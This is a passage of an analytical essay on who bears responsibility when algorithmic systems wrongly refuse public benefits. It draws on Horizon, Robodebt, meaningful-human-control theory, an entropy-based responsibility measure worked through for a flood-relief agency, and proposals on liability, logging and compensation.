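Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, showed shortfalls that often did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the people who ran its local branches, who used Horizon but could not examine the data behind its figures. Courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, and legislation quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

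In the benefits scandals, however, blame fell first on claimants, whom Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare-benefits checks accused of owing money or committing fraud. Criticism later reached agencies and ministers, but junior officials were not the main target. Elish gives a reason to expect this, since she thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a sudden, highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrong benefit decisions also usually come to light slowly.

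After the death in 2007 of Peter Connelly, a London toddler known as Baby P, The Sun newspaper ran a petition to sack the social workers involved. That case did not depend on a risk score, but it suggests what could happen to a child protection supervisor who overrode a high score before a child died. The written reason for the override would be on file under the supervisor's name, while a supervisor who had gone along with a low score could cite the score in their defence.

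The flood caseworker is somewhere between these cases. If a newspaper published a photograph of the family in the school hall, the name on the letter could suddenly matter. The agency could then say that a trained official had made the decision, after already using the same official to justify buying the software. This is the second flaw that Green identifies in human oversight.

### What meaningful control would require

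*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responds to the responsibility gap by separating human control from human presence. It turns "meaningful human control", at first a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons, into two necessary conditions. A system can meet both without a person approving each action, and having an official at every screen does not guarantee that it meets either.

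The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its staff and their software, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure to meet this condition with a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the program was detecting snow and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

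The flood software makes the same sort of mistake. It should respond to whether a family lost its home, but it responds to whether a property record exists. For most households the two go together. An agency can look for such failures by changing one fact at a time, for example by removing the property record of a test family whose home was destroyed and checking whether the decision changes. In principle, the caseworker could add the missing information so that the system as a whole responds to the loss of the home, but this will seldom happen when the caseworker has four minutes and the recommendation is at the top of the screen.

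The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if one person has only the first kind of understanding and another has only the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

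This could happen at the flood agency. A data analyst knows that caravans rarely have property records, but assumes that officials catch those cases. The caseworker knows that their own name is on the decision, but assumes that the software has checked for a home, so nobody is in control even though both people are conscientious.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. This seems fairer to caseworkers than expecting them to catch every error. If a caseworker reports that four minutes is too short to review a case, they have done much of what anyone could ask, and a manager who reads the report and changes nothing can no longer claim not to have known about the problem.

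Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the two conditions do not guarantee a just system. A system can respond faithfully to bad reasons. Robodebt, for example, responded quite well to a government's wish for savings. People may also disagree about whose reasons a system should follow.

### Measuring the reviewer's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure, based on information theory, of a reviewer's causal responsibility, meaning the person's actual contribution to outcomes. They distinguish this from role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns to someone, which the measure does not cover.

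If Y is the system's output and Z is the final outcome, the person's share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone sees the system's output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If officials always follow the system, knowing its output removes all the uncertainty and their share is 0. If the outcome is unrelated to the output, their share is 1.

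Suppose the flood agency pays all 6,000 recommended grants automatically, and officials reverse 18% of the 4,000 recommended refusals. A recommended grant leaves no uncertainty about the final decision. The entropy of an event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so each recommended refusal, with p = 0.18, leaves 0.68 bits. Recommended refusals are 40% of the cases, so H(Z|Y) is about 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.27. The agency refuses 3,280 households, or 32.8%, so H(Z) is about 0.91. The officials' share is 0.27/0.91, or about 0.30.

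If officials reverse only 1% of refusals, H(Z|Y) falls to 0.032 and H(Z) is 0.97, so their share is about 0.03. An official's name is on every refusal in both cases.

The score is useful for challenging an agency's claim that its officials make the decisions. It does not measure how well those officials decide, as a comparison of four reviewers shows.

| What the reviewer does with the 4,000 refusals | Share reversed | Score | Errors left |
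|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 40, all of them wrong | 1% | 0.03 | 760 |
| Reverses 400 wrong refusals and 320 correct ones | 18% | 0.30 | 720 |
| Reverses exactly the 800 wrong refusals | 20% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each file | 50% | 0.55 | About 2,000 |

The coin-tosser scores much higher than the perfect reviewer. The measure also averages over many cases, so it cannot show who was responsible for refusing the caravan family. And the worked figures assume that the officials' reversals do not simply follow other information inside the system. Under the general version of the formula, which accounts for everything the system collected and calculated, an official who reversed only the refusals with the software's lowest confidence scores would get no credit for those reversals.

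A score of 0.03 may mean that the system is excellent, that the official is careless, or that the manager allowed only four minutes per file. The formula has no term for the manager because it attributes the outcome only to the reviewer and the machine. Since a machine cannot be held responsible, responsibility for the other 0.97 belongs to whoever designed, bought and configured it and arranged the work around it.

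Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system with a perfectly rational operator. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share fell below 20%. This can be sensible, because a rational person relies on the better source. The share was higher when the operator and the designers disagreed strongly about how bad each kind of error was. Similarly, a caseworker who considers wrongful refusals far worse than the supplier did would have reason to go against the software more often.

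Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control could also produce the same score. In this model, they differ only in whether the operator must act to allow something or to prevent it. But the model leaves out time, and a supervisor who has seconds to stop each of 10,000 decisions is in a different position from an official who must approve them.

### How people see their own share, and how others assign blame

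People seem to have a reasonable sense of how much they contribute to decisions they make with a system's help. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The predictions of the paper's model of responsibility correlated strongly with participants' measured contribution and with their own ratings of it. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

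In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. A caseworker who fails to notice that the software has recommended a wrong refusal is in a similar position to the human in the second case.

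For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected a treatment recommendation from an AI system and the patient came to harm. If the system had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

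An official who expects the public to reason like this has a selfish motive to agree with the computer, in addition to the pressure from override notes and time targets. But neither experiment involves a public agency. Researchers could describe a flood refusal to participants, vary whether the official had four minutes or thirty, and ask them to divide the blame among the official, the agency and the supplier. It would be especially useful to know whether the shorter time changes how people assign blame.

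### Putting responsibility where the control is

Naming a senior owner would be the most direct remedy. Thompson proposes that organisations appoint overseers in advance, who must monitor how the organisation works and fix any defects they see or recommend changes. If a disaster follows, investigators then know whom to ask, even if many other people contributed. At the flood agency, the owner should control the cut-off score and the time allowed per file, and be able to pause refusals. Without those powers, the owner would take the blame for harm they could not prevent.

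Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, and admits that the two conflict. The people who know most about the software work with its managers every day. An agency could partly solve this by having an internal owner and an outside auditor who reports to someone else.

Holding the supplier liable is difficult. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, but not purely financial loss, so a family could not use it to claim a missing grant. It is more practical for the agency to compensate the family and recover the cost from the supplier under their contract.

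The contract should divide that cost according to who controlled the cause of the harm. The supplier would pay for faults in its design, such as the rule about property records, and the agency would pay for its own choices, such as the cut-off score or the four minutes. Telling these apart requires audit rights. If a supplier refuses access to the evidence, the contract could include a presumption that the fault was in the software, which would give the supplier a good reason to open its records.

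Logs usually record what the official clicked. They should also record the conditions of the review: how many files were waiting, how long the official had been working, what the screen displayed first, which documents the official opened, and who set the time limit. An investigator could then distinguish an official who skimmed a file with half an hour to spare from one whose working conditions made a proper review impossible. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, though in practice nearly all of it falls on users. Logging the name of the manager who set the time limit would shift some of that burden back to the deployer. Managers should not use the same log to rank staff by speed.

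*Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) sets conditions that an aid agency must meet before it starts using an AI system. These include having reviewers with real authority, providing an appeal route that people can use, and deciding in advance who receives a remedy when harm occurs. Vinck and Pham would mostly not allow a system that cannot meet such conditions. Deciding on remedies in advance is sensible because an agency that has already spent its budget has little left for compensation.

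### Compensation without an application

An agency that finds a fault could pay everyone the fault affected, without waiting for applications or for proof that an official was careless. Families should be paid even if philosophers still disagree about who was responsible. Matthias points out that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that nobody is to blame for.

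Compensation can also change how the agency behaves. At $40 an hour for reviewers, the agency saves about $29,000 by spending four minutes on each refusal instead of fifteen. If it has to pay $20 for each day of a wrongful refusal, and the average one lasts 60 days, each one it prevents saves $1,200. The longer reviews would then pay for themselves if they prevented 25 wrongful refusals.

That works only if wrongful refusals are discovered. If the agency finds one in ten, the expected cost of each falls to $120, and the longer review has to prevent about 245 of them to pay for itself. Automatic compensation could also discourage an agency from looking for its own mistakes. An outside auditor should therefore draw the sample, and compensation should come from a separate fund so that paying one flooded family for the agency's error doesn't reduce the relief available to others.

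Paying arrears and a daily rate may not repair all the harm. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that institutions should acknowledge and repair the alternatives that a failed decision closed off. For the caravan family, this might mean help finding another pitch if the money would have secured one in the week of the flood.

### Someone to address

There is a decent argument for keeping the caseworker's name on the letter. A family that has lost its home may find it easier to speak to a person than to write to "the department". An official can hear that the family lived in a caravan, realise why there was no record and look again. Officials may also be more careful if they expect to explain a decision to the person it affects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise want there to be "a place to turn to" when something goes wrong.

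The argument is about contact, though, which an agency can provide without making the junior official take the blame. The official who answers the phone needs the power to reopen the file and make a provisional payment. Otherwise they can only apologise to the family. The letter should also identify the senior official responsible for the rule and for the four minutes. Publishing junior officials' full names could expose them to abuse, so a direct line and a case reference may be enough for them.

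Ji makes a related criticism, that research on oversight mostly concerns the professional using the system. The person subject to the decision also needs a chance to understand and question it. A caseworker with time to talk can help them do that, which is a better reason to have a caseworker than needing someone to sign off on the decision.

### Who answers under each arrangement

The caseworker's difficulty arises only when officials review each case. When a system decides under supervision, no official has confirmed the decision to refuse the family, so a junior employee is less likely to become a scapegoat. But there may also be nobody who knows the file. When the agency relies on appeals, it can blame the family for missing a deadline or sending the wrong document. If a citizens' panel approved the rules, the agency could try to blame the panel, even though the agency chose the options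 and ran the software.

| Arrangement | Who controls the outcome | Who is formally responsible | Who tends to get the blame | Who can give redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The official in part; otherwise those who set the recommendation, the evidence shown and the time allowed | The agency, usually acting through the official | The official after a sudden, public harm; in slower cases, often the claimant and later the agency | The agency, a tribunal or a court |
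| Human on the loop | Those who set the rules and cut-offs; the supervisor only by pausing or changing the system | The agency or its head | The people the system accuses at first, then the agency and ministers if the fault becomes public | The agency, by reopening cases in bulk, or a court |
| Review on request | The system and its designers, unless someone appeals; then the reviewer | The agency | Often the claimant, for appealing late or lacking proof | The reviewer or a tribunal, usually for one case at a time |
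| Society in the loop | Whoever can approve, change or stop the rules, which is usually still the agency | The agency | Unclear, though the agency could point to the public's approval | The agency; a panel can at most have the rule changed or suspended |
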